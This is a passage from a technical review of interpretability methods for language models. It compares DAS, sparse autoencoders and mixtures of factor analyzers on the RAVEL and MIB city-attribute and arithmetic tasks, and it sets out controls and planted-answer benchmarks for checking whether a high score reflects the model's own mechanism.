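The other challenge came from a method that doesn't look for directions across the whole activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from evidence that activations form clusters. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, divides the space into regions and learns a few directions of variation inside each one. It models an activation x in region k as

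x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are its local directions, z is how far the activation lies along each direction, and ε is noise. Training uses no labels and adjusts the regions and directions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For a new activation, the method computes the probability that it belongs to each region and its position within that region. These numbers are the features, and one can swap any of them.

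For example, suppose that European cities cluster around (4, 8) and Asian cities around (−8, 6). Paris, at (5, 10), is the European centre plus an offset of (1, 2). To swap the continent, we replace the European centre with the Asian one and keep the offset, which gives (−7, 8). This point is in the Asian region but keeps what distinguished Paris from other European cities.

Shafran and colleagues trained the mixture on activations from MIB's training data and selected features with the same kind of mask that MIB uses for autoencoders. These are the best-layer accuracies they report, in per cent:

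| Model and attribute | Autoencoder features | Neurons | Mixture of factor analyzers | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, continent | 71.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2 2B, country | 56.1 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2 2B, language | 58.9 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, continent | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country | 57.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, language | 56.8 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 69.1 |

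The mixture scored higher than the autoencoder features in every row, and higher than the neurons in every row except country in Gemma-2. Shafran and colleagues also report that it performs better than DAS on continent.

The mixture's leads over DAS on continent are only 1.5 points and 0.5 points. Shafran and colleagues scored the mixture on MIB's validation data but took the other methods' scores from MIB, so the methods weren't tested on the same pairs. Their figures for DAS also differ a little from MIB's published table, which has 85 and 83 for continent. Against those figures, the mixture is less than a point ahead in Gemma-2 and more than a point behind in Llama-3.1. I would call the two methods tied on continent, with DAS still ahead on country and language.

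A tie is still impressive for a method whose coordinates come from unlabelled activations. Shafran and colleagues also tried swapping only the region centres in Gemma-2, without the positions inside the regions. The scores hardly changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country. The region an activation falls in therefore carries nearly all the information about these attributes that the method can use. This could work for continent if cities on the same continent lie near one another. It helps less with telling country from language, because French-speaking cities in France would be neighbours whether cities were grouped by country or by language.

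### Are the tests fair to sparse autoencoders?

The simplest defense of autoencoders is that they are trained without labels. DAS learns a new set of directions for each attribute, using the same kind of swap as the test, whereas an autoencoder has to cover every concept in the model. It would be surprising if the autoencoder scored higher. Mueller and colleagues accept this and treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods.

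The lack of labels explains why autoencoders score lower than DAS, but not why they fail to beat neurons. Neurons have no labels either, and both MIB and the GPT-2 study use the same kind of mask to select neurons and autoencoder features. If the autoencoder had separated country and language into different features, selecting the right features should have been easier than selecting the right neurons.

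Selecting the right features can be difficult, and RAVEL's results suggest that the selection went wrong for language. The same autoencoder, at the same layer, had a Cause score of 70.0 for country but only 5.0 for language. Its Disentangle score for country was 55.2, close to that of plain DAS. The autoencoder is unlikely to have captured almost nothing about language, since a city's country already predicts most of it. More likely, the classifier picked too few of the relevant features, or ones that later layers ignore.

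A mask trained on swaps should do better, but sparse features make it harder to train. In the GPT-2 study, about 98 per cent of the features were inactive on a typical input. If one feature represents being in Japan, including it in the mask affects the result only when the base or source city is Japanese, whereas a neuron usually has a non-zero value for every city, so every pair helps to decide whether it belongs in the mask. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because MIB's training set for the city attributes has 100,000 examples, as Arad and colleagues report. With two cities in each example and RAVEL's 158 countries, an average country would appear about 1,270 times, so a shortage of relevant examples would mainly affect rare countries.

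Scores have been higher on *SAEBench*'s version of RAVEL, which also trains its masks on swaps. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one set of autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B reached a Cause score of 69.8 and an isolation score of 73.6 on this version, for an average of 71.7. The average had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points over five training runs with different random seeds, so luck in training doesn't explain the result. These autoencoders seem to change one attribute and leave others unchanged much of the time.

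The difference between that 71.7 and the 52.8 that RAVEL's autoencoder averaged on cities doesn't show progress, because the model, the autoencoders and the way of selecting features all differ. SAEBench also tests only autoencoders, as Mueller and colleagues point out, so a good score on it doesn't show that autoencoder features are better than neurons. Applying a mask to the neurons of the same layer, with the same pairs, would allow that comparison.

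Training may also be part of the explanation. Chaudhary and Geiger note that their best autoencoder also had the most advanced design, and they suggest that results may improve as autoencoders do. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes a short extra round of training, on 15 million tokens, that penalises changes in the model's output as well as errors in the rebuilt activation. This raised the RAVEL scores of autoencoders with standard ReLU features but lowered those of top-k autoencoders. Autoencoders trained end to end from the start had notably lower RAVEL scores, although the model predicted text about equally well with them. The two Apollo autoencoders, also trained end to end, were similarly poor at separating country from continent.

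An autoencoder can therefore become better at preserving the model's behaviour without becoming better at separating concepts. This isn't very surprising, because neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty on active features measures whether attributes are separated. A feature that fires for Japanese cities and promotes both "Japan" and "Japanese" would do well on both, but swapping it would change the model's answers about both country and language.

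The choice of training text may matter more than the method's design. MIB's autoencoders come from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two general-purpose collections, so their features are spread across all the subjects in ordinary text. The mixture of factor analyzers was trained on activations from the benchmark's own city prompts. Some of its lead over the autoencoders, which was 14 points for continent in Gemma-2, could come from its training text rather than its use of regions. But RAVEL's autoencoder was trained only on sentences about the relevant kind of entity and still did badly, though its poor feature selection makes that result hard to interpret.

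Shafran and colleagues also criticise autoencoders because most of their active features don't seem to relate to the text at hand. By their measure, interpretable features made up 29 per cent of an autoencoder's reconstruction, weighted by size, against 96 per cent for the mixture. But the two figures come from different procedures. For autoencoders, a language model judged whether a published description of each feature fitted the context. For positions inside a region, graduate students judged whether an activation's neighbours shared a theme that distant activations lacked, which may well be an easier test to pass. A feature also doesn't have to be interpretable to work in a swap. DAS finds directions that work in swaps, although its training doesn't require them to be ones a person could name.

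There is no known reason in principle why an autoencoder couldn't match DAS on these attributes. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that features whose directions span the DAS subspaces could do equally well. Published autoencoders haven't yet done so for country and language, but Mueller and colleagues are sceptical only about concepts that the researcher can name in advance. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, which a test with a fixed list of attributes can't measure. For concepts named in advance, an informative experiment would be to train an autoencoder on the same city activations as the mixture, select its features with the same mask, and score both on the same pairs as the neurons.

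## Checking that a high score comes from the model

The methods that score highest on country, language and continent train on the results of swaps, which is also a reason to check their scores. A direction that the model already uses for a city's country will produce the desired answers, but so will one that works through a route the model doesn't normally use. The same doubt applies to isolation, because the extra losses in multi-task DAS reward any direction that changes the country and keeps the language, even if the model doesn't separate the two.

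### A direction that borrows its effect

A swap along a direction can change the answer only if the two activations differ along it and later layers respond to the change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these two conditions can hold for different reasons. Suppose one direction varies with the concept, but later layers ignore it (they call this "causally disconnected"). A second direction would affect the output, but it has the same value for every input ("dormant"). Swapping along the sum of the two directions can change the answer, even though swapping along either one alone does nothing.

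Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and the output 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The output always equals the input, and the third hidden number carries it there. Let x be the country value from the earlier drawing, 10 for Paris and −5 for Tokyo. The activations are then (10, 0, 10) and (−5, 0, −5). A swap from Tokyo into Paris along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 goes as follows:

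- Along this direction Paris is at 10/√2 and Tokyo at −5/√2, so Paris has to move by −15/√2.
- The new activation is (10, 0, 10) + (−7.5, −7.5, 0) = (2.5, −7.5, 10).
- The output is 0 × 2.5 + 2 × (−7.5) + 10 = −5.

The network now outputs Tokyo's country, although the third number still has Paris's value. This happens because the first number differs between the cities, and the second, which is 0 for every real input, affects the output.

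The hidden layer of an MLP is a likely place for this to happen. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 units, and a matrix reduces their values to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the space, therefore have no effect on anything later. To test whether a result depends on them, a researcher can split the learned direction into the part that the matrix discards and the part that it passes on, then swap along the second part only. If the effect disappears, it depended on the discarded part.

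Makelov and colleagues ran the test on a name-completion task. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go out and John gives something to someone, GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses the order in which the names first appear, that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 supply this information, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for name order, one in that MLP and one in the residual stream. Swapping in the opposite order along either direction should make the model answer "John".

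| What they swapped | Share of the lead removed | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that affects later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name-copying heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

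The lead is the log odds of the right name over the wrong one, so a swap that removes more than 100 per cent of it puts the wrong name ahead. In the test, the direction in the MLP lost most of its effect, while the one in the residual stream lost little. Every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 is visible to some later part of the model, so the test there kept only the part that three attention heads known to copy the name can read.

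Testing on held-out data did not expose the problem, because the MLP direction still worked on sentences with new names, objects and places and a new template. Makelov and colleagues then gave the MLP random weights, scaled so that its output had the usual size. They trained a new direction in this random layer and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. The effect was stronger than before, though the random layer had learned nothing about names.

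### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that representations in a network generally vary along directions that the next step ignores, so a faithful feature may well include some of that variation.

They show that the test can also fail a good direction. In the small network, the obviously faithful direction is (0, 0, 1), and a swap along it moves the output from 10 to −5. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with that part alone moves the output only to 7, a fifth of the way. The same calculation for the misleading direction gives an output of 4, two fifths of the way, so the test would rank the wrong direction higher.

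This result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues swap along the line that the remaining part spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length one. Both directions then become (0, 2, 1)/√5, and both swaps move the output all the way to −5. Because the network has a single output, only one direction can affect it, so no version of the test can tell the two apart here. The example shows how a borrowed effect arises, but it isn't evidence for or against the test. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions that affect later layers, so two directions can still differ after shortening, and the test may be able to tell them apart.

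Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They repeated the search and again found an accuracy of about 4 per cent in the MLP, against 70 per cent in the residual stream. They interpret the 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the lead can shrink without changing any answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, its lead is halved but it remains the more likely answer. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that consistently removes half the lead is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

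Makelov and colleagues also found directions in the MLPs of GPT2-XL that changed the model's answer about a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. But they fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction might only switch the model to the other answer in the pair, and would probably fail on any other fact.

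This exchange is fairly reassuring for someone reading a benchmark score. An MLP direction that changes 4.2 per cent of answers would not score well on RAVEL or MIB, and using 100 directions instead of one raised the figure only to 13 per cent. None of these experiments produced a borrowed effect with high accuracy on new inputs. But the random MLP result is hard to explain away, and it shows that DAS can find an effect in a layer that contains no information about the concept.

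RAVEL and MIB swap activations in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, because everything computed earlier at that token passes through it. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. RAVEL keeps 800 cities for Llama2-7B, so for any one template their activations can differ in at most 799 of 4,096 directions. The activations are the same for every city in the remaining directions, of which there are more than 3,000, and some of these presumably affect the answer when changed. A feature with 512 directions could include a few of them. To check, a tester can use PCA to find the main directions in which the activations of real cities vary, restrict the feature to those directions, and repeat the swaps.

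Another useful control is to swap the whole activation at the same place. In the name-completion task, swapping the whole MLP activation had no effect, while swapping a single direction inside it did. This isn't conclusive, because two parts of the MLP might both carry the information and cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely to happen in every such layer. The control would also be useful for HyperDAS, which often wrote the country into punctuation at layer 29. If swapping the entire activation at the punctuation mark between two prompts leaves the country unchanged, the country probably isn't stored there.

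### Featurizers that can fit anything

DAS can only rotate the activation, which limits how much it can invent. The definition of a featurizer asks only that it be invertible, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is too weak. Without further limits, some featurizer will match any causal model perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

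- One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network's units can accommodate the causal model's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

An example with cities shows why. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough featurizer can identify Paris from the activation, look up "France" and write it into a coordinate labelled country. After the swap, the inverse must return an activation that makes the remaining layers output "Japan", and the third condition guarantees that one exists. The featurizer then stores which country each city is in, while the model supplies only a distinct activation for each city and a way to output the answer.

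A proof that such a featurizer exists doesn't mean that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear one, using a reversible network whose layers can be run backwards exactly. In the first task, each of two pairs held either equal or unequal vectors, and the network had to decide whether both pairs were of the same kind. Guessing is right half the time. With a rotation as the featurizer, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer of a small trained network, which seems to show where the network holds the two comparisons. With the non-linear featurizer, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so this apparent finding disappeared. The most flexible version still exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

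One causal model, which copies the first vector, stayed at about 50 per cent with every featurizer. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the featurizer being too small. When they cut the training data to 1,000 examples, the featurizer got over 99 per cent of those examples right. The theorem describes an extreme form of memorising that real featurizers only partly achieve.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from training, on the name-completion task. The non-linear featurizer scored 100 per cent on models with random weights. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to manage the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer featurizer scored nearly 100 per cent at every snapshot. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the featurizer could still match the causal model to them.

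These tests used new sentences but not new names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the non-linear featurizer failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still scored perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. This is the paper's most useful result for testers, because it gives them an easy way to check whether a high score comes from the model or from the featurizer. A flexible featurizer's high score on cities it was trained on can't show that the score comes from the model.

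### Judging the non-linear entries

The non-linear extensions of DAS in MIB's 2025 competition are less exposed to this problem because they used their extra network only during training. If the final featurizer is a rotation, the theorem doesn't apply to the result. It could apply to an entry that submits a non-linear featurizer and its inverse. The mixture of factor analyzers isn't a rotation either, but it learns its regions without labels or swaps, so only the mask that selects its features can adapt to the desired answers.

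One partial safeguard for a tester who wants a flexible featurizer is to restrict it to a rotation. The theorem doesn't apply to rotations, but they give wrong results if the model stores the concept in a curved shape. Sutter and colleagues advise the restriction only when there is reason to think the concept is linear. Rotations can also produce high scores that don't come from the model. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier researchers sometimes got above-chance results from DAS-like methods on random networks, and in their own tests the rotation was sometimes more accurate than the model was at the task.

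Testing on unseen entities detects memorising, but not a featurizer that has learned a general rule of its own, for example that names ending in "burg" tend to be German. Such a rule works on new cities and depends little on what the model has learned.

The remaining option is to report accuracy at several levels of flexibility: the original coordinates, a rotation, then non-linear featurizers with one, two, four and eight layers. In the largest Pythia model, simpler featurizers became sufficient as training went on, and the rotation's accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy. This pattern is consistent with the model having learned to represent the variable in a simple form. But nobody has a principled rule for how much accuracy should justify an extra layer. Sutter and colleagues admit that they find the linear result more convincing but can't formally explain why. Researchers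 had the same argument about probes some years earlier and did not resolve it.

### Swaps that create impossible activations

An interchange intervention takes every value from a real input, but the combination can still be one that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this usually happens. For example, if the activations for some class fill a circle of radius 10 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (10, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 10) gives (10, 10), which is 14.1 from the centre and outside the circle. Enough swaps will always produce a point outside the original shape, unless that shape is a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

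They also measured how far activations altered by three other methods were from natural ones. The methods were shifting activations by the average difference between two groups, replacing them with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns the size of the feature. For each method, the altered activations were further from natural activations than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

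A shift of this kind is harmless if the next layers discard whatever is unusual about the activation. But it may also activate a pathway that is normally inactive and happens to give the expected answer, as the dormant direction did. Or it may change behaviour that the test never examines. After a swap, the model could give the expected answers about Paris's country, language and continent but a wrong one about its currency. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. The shift matters less to a researcher who only wants to control the answer than to one who says that the model normally computes the country this way.

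Distance alone is therefore a poor test. In the small network, the faithful swap along (0, 0, 1) produces (10, 0, −5), which is also impossible, because the first and third numbers are equal for every real input. It lies 10.6 from the nearest activation that any input could produce. The misleading swap lies only 9.2 away. What makes the second one suspicious is that its effect comes entirely from a number that real inputs never change. (Even this judgement assumes that the three numbers are meaningful units. Makelov and colleagues show that in a rotated set of coordinates, the two directions exchange roles, and they rest their case on real components such as MLPs instead.)

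The problem is especially awkward for country and language because the pairs that best separate them are those whose cities differ in both. A perfect country swap on such a pair often describes a city that doesn't exist, such as a French-speaking city in Japan. Some swaps do describe real cities, though. With Angers as the base and Aarau as the source, a country swap should produce a French-speaking Swiss city, such as Geneva. With Arras and Antwerp, it should produce a French-speaking Belgian city, such as Liège. A tester could score these pairs separately and check whether the swapped activations lie near those of the real cities. If a feature isolates the country only on pairs that produce impossible cities, its score deserves little trust.

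Grant and colleagues add a loss during fitting that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence and left the accuracy unchanged, so the score in that experiment apparently didn't depend on the abnormal part of the activations. A modified loss, applied only to the directions that matter for the output, also helped swaps work on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. They present both losses as a first step. Any such loss would have difficulty with a combination like a French-speaking city in Japan, because there is no natural example to stay close to.

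### Arbitrary labels

If a method is flexible enough to produce any answer, a high score may come from the method rather than the model. A tester can measure this flexibility by refitting the method on nonsensical labels and checking its score. Researchers first used such control tasks to find out how much a probe could memorise. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic behaviours by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, adapted them to causal tests. DAS performed very well on the benchmark, and the control was meant to make its comparison with other methods fairer.

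One way to make the labels arbitrary is to give each city a random country, so that Angers goes with Peru and Arras with Japan. Nothing about the cities predicts these labels, so a method can succeed only by memorising them. This control is informative when the test cities also appear in the fitting data, as in RAVEL's Context setting, but every method must fail it on new cities. RAVEL already includes a similar task, the past tense of verbs, which its probes could only memorise.

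Alternatively, one can keep cities grouped by country but scramble the country names, so that a swap from any Japanese city should make the model answer "Peru". A method could learn this mapping for new cities too, because the activation does identify Japan. But the model's representation of Japan should not be connected to the word "Peru". If DAS succeeds anyway, it has found directions that can make the model output an arbitrary word, and its success with "Japan" is weaker evidence that it found the mechanism the model normally uses.

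The number to report is the difference in success rate between the real and the arbitrary labels. If a country feature changes the answer 70 per cent of the time with the real labels and 60 per cent with scrambled names, most of its success could come from the method. If the rate with scrambled names is only 5 per cent, most of the success probably doesn't come from the method. Both fits need the same data, feature size and training time, because a longer fit memorises more.

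### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as the model but random weights, so it has learned nothing about cities. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2018 study that used this control in image recognition. It tested a then popular family of methods for highlighting the pixels behind a classification and found that the results didn't depend on whether the network had been trained.

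Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem with one common measure, in which a language model describes what activates each feature and researchers check how well the description predicts the feature's activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders can score about as well on a transformer with random weights as on a trained one. A readable description is therefore not evidence that the model learned the concept. Swap scores may not fail in the same way, because a swap also has to produce the right answer.

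*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the related question of whether autoencoders beat random baselines. For the city attributes, one could give an autoencoder random feature directions, train the usual mask on it, and score it on the same pairs as the trained autoencoder. This comparison seems worth making because trained autoencoder features mostly failed to beat plain neurons in MIB. If random directions did equally well, training the autoencoder would have contributed nothing to the score.

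The control needs adjusting for a language model because an untrained copy of Llama would answer every prompt wrongly, so RAVEL's filter would leave no data. The tester can reuse the cities and labels chosen for the trained model and compare only two candidate answers, as Sutter and colleagues did with names. Random guessing would then score about 50 per cent.

With familiar cities, an untrained model's score above that floor measures memorising. With new cities, the score should stay near the floor, though perhaps not exactly at it, because even random layers pass on the tokens of the name, and a fragment such as "burg" or "ville" is a clue to the country. The untrained model's score on new cities is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well a method can do from spelling alone. Where a developer has published snapshots from training, as with Pythia, the tester can also check whether the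 score rises when the model learns the task or was already high.

### The controls in order

The first three controls reuse the feature the tester has already fitted, so they take little compute and should come first. Each of the other controls requires a new fit.

| Control | Result that casts doubt on the score | What a good result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test on new cities in new wordings | The score falls to the floor, so the method memorised its data | A borrowed effect, which carried over to new names and templates in GPT-2's MLP |
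| 2. Swap the whole activation at the same token and layer | The whole swap leaves the country unchanged, but the feature changes it | A feature that takes an unusual route at a place where the model does keep the country |
| 3. Restrict the feature to directions in which real cities vary, and score pairs whose combination exists | The effect disappears | Side effects on prompts outside the test |
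| 4. Refit with arbitrary labels | The score is close to the one with real labels | A feature for something that goes with the country, such as the language |
| 5. Refit on an untrained copy | New cities score well above the floor | Artefacts that need trained weights, such as a dormant direction that training connected to the output |
| 6. Refit with simpler featurizers | Only the most flexible one succeeds | A simple featurizer that succeeds by a borrowed effect |

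A bad result in the sixth row is the hardest to interpret, because the model may store the concept in a complicated form. The controls are also more useful for detecting a false success than for explaining a failure. If a feature passes all six controls but still changes the language along with the country, we need a model with a planted answer to tell whether the method or the original model is responsible.

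## Finding a known answer to test against

Researchers have no known answer to test interpretability methods against in a trained language model, because nobody knows independently where the model holds a city's country, or whether it holds country apart from language. In MIB, DAS's best score for country in Llama-3.1 was 64. That score doesn't show whether DAS missed a separate country variable or the model has none. In the first case, researchers need a better method. In the second, no faithful method will do much better, and they need a different causal model.

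### Looking for the carry in two-digit addition

Another of MIB's tasks shows how hard it is to interpret a low score. Mueller and colleagues propose that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children are taught to at school. Their causal model splits both numbers into tens and units and has a variable for the carry, which is 1 if the units add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer depends only on the units, and the digits before it are the sum of the two tens digits and the carry. If the base input is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and the source input is 30 + 47, where it is 0, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

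The table gives each method's interchange intervention accuracy for the carry, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Mask on neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Mask on PCA | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Full replacement | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

Mueller and colleagues judge the Gemma-2 results to be at chance and find "only faint signs of success" in Llama-3.1. They think the models differ because Llama-3.1 reads a two-digit number as one token, whereas Gemma-2 reads each digit separately. They suggest the scores may be low because the models have no carry variable, or because they represent it in a non-linear form that none of these methods can isolate.

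Even DAS's score of 65 may have nothing to do with the carry. Half of MIB's pairs combine two random sums. In the other half, the two sums differ in the carry but the numbers being added have the same tens digits, so a feature that holds the tens digit of the answer looks exactly like a carry feature.

| Base | Source | Right answer after a carry swap | Answer if the swap copies the source's tens digit |
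|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 |
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 82 |

Mueller and colleagues think this is the likely explanation because they found a "total failure" on the random pairs. Copying the tens digit would score a little over 50 on the whole test. If both kinds of pair count equally towards the score of 65, DAS got at least 30 per cent of the random pairs right, which isn't much, since leaving the model unchanged would get about half of them right.

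The scores can't show whether Llama-3.1 has a carry variable, because a model can add correctly without one. For example, it could estimate that 17 + 75 is between 88 and 97 and work out separately that the answer ends in 2, which leaves only 92. More flexible featurizers wouldn't answer the question either, because a flexible enough one can find almost any variable in a network that solves the task.

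### Building the answer into a network

Researchers can test a method on a network built to contain a known algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that translates a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, so whoever wrote the program knows what each part of the network does. But *Tracr* also says that such networks are limited in what they can express and how realistic they are, and that a full language model is unlikely to be compiled this way. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, add that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. A method could do well on such a network and still fail on a trained one, where superposition is a large part of the difficulty.

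Gupta and colleagues therefore train ordinary transformers to implement known programs. InterpBench contains 86 of them. For 85 the plan is a program compiled by Tracr, and for the last it is a simplified version of the circuit that earlier researchers had found for the name-completion task with Mary and John. Training assigns each variable in the plan to a component of the network and combines three losses:

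- The network has to give the right output when nobody intervenes.
- Swapping a component between two inputs has to change the output in the same way as swapping the corresponding variable in the plan.
- Swapping a component that has no role in the plan must leave the output unchanged.

Only the last loss is new. Gupta and colleagues found that without it, components outside the plan did some of the computation, so the supposedly known circuit was wrong. They used it to train the 16 networks in their main evaluation, continuing until every swap in the validation data gave the planned result.

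Even so, the plan may be incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They consider zeroing unreliable, but concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate.

Testing methods on known circuits can reveal differences that other comparisons miss. Earlier comparisons relied largely on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, and they found no clear difference between two circuit-finding methods, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) and subnetwork probing. On InterpBench, where the circuits are known, ACDC was clearly better.

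MIB includes a similar test, with one small transformer trained on the name-completion task. Each method scores every connection between components by how important it seems, and Mueller and colleagues compare the scores with the known circuit. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random connection from the circuit has a higher score than a random connection outside it. If two circuit connections score 0.9 and 0.4 and three others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the circuit connection has the higher score in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores should give about 0.5.

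| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (on activations) | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

Exact edge patching did surprisingly badly, ranking connections outside the circuit above those inside it 72 per cent of the time. It replaces the activation passing through one connection at a time and measures the exact effect on the output. The best method in the table only approximates that effect, using gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when several change together.

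Without a known circuit, this would have been easy to miss. In GPT-2, where nobody knows the true circuit, MIB scores a method by how closely its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, and there exact edge patching did better than any other method on name completion. The two tests use different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a method can evidently look excellent by the usual measure and still do badly where someone can check its answer. (The 0.44 for random scores also shows how noisy a test on one small network can be.)

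The AUROC result is about circuits and doesn't show whether DAS or an autoencoder can find a concept inside an activation. Gupta and colleagues left autoencoders out because each of their networks performs a single task and has too few features. They propose planting variables in subspaces instead of whole components, which would allow tests of DAS as well.

Testing country and language would take at least two such networks. The first would hold the two attributes in separate subspaces, and the second would hold only the country and derive the language from it in a later layer. A trustworthy method should isolate the country in the first network but not in the second. If it reported success in both, it would be reporting a separation that doesn't exist in the second.

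A method that fails on a planted network may still work on a real model. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their InterpBench networks were unusually small, possibly because they trained the networks to perfect accuracy, and this may have handicapped the gradient-based methods. A method can therefore fail because of how researchers planted the answer, and such a failure would be weak evidence about how well it works on Llama. Gupta and colleagues go too far when they call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method which fails on these simple networks won't be faithful on large ones.

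### Synthetic activations

A researcher can test an autoencoder without a language model by making up features, adding them together to produce artificial activations, and checking whether the autoencoder recovers the features from the sums.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests autoencoders on artificial activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known random directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. The autoencoders were given the right number of features and the right target for how many should be active. Three common types reproduced 67 to 73 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth type, the top-k autoencoder, recovered them almost perfectly in one of the two versions of the test. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

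Independent random directions are simpler than a city's attributes. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate larger sets of features that can be correlated, as country and language are, or arranged in a hierarchy, as countries are within continents. They argue that the data are realistic because autoencoders trained on them behave in several ways like those trained on language models. For example, autoencoders that reconstruct their input better don't reliably learn better features. They also found that matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active features one after another, improved their reconstructions by exploiting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the true ones. This failure would be hard to detect without knowing the true features.

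Known features also let researchers test the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains 35 autoencoders on data from SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. It adds three deliberately damaged autoencoders, including one with its output directions shuffled, and a perfect one built with the true features. A benchmark that doesn't score the perfect autoencoder above the damaged ones isn't measuring what it should. The same check would be useful for a score like Disentangle, on which a method that does nothing can beat one that does something.

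Synthetic activations have two limits, however. They assume that a model adds up sparse features along straight directions, so if Llama represents country in some other way, the test uses the wrong kind of representation. They also come without later layers or answers, so they can show whether an autoencoder recovers a feature but not whether a model uses it. A failure is still informative because the data have exactly the structure that autoencoders are meant to exploit, but a success shows only that the method works if real activations share that structure.

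### Sentences with known concepts

Researchers can also keep a real language model and control the text they give it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar that fixes four concepts in each one. (The paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, and it shares its lead author with MIB.)

| Concept | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Voice | active, passive |
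| Tense | present, past |
| Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | news, science, fantasy, other |

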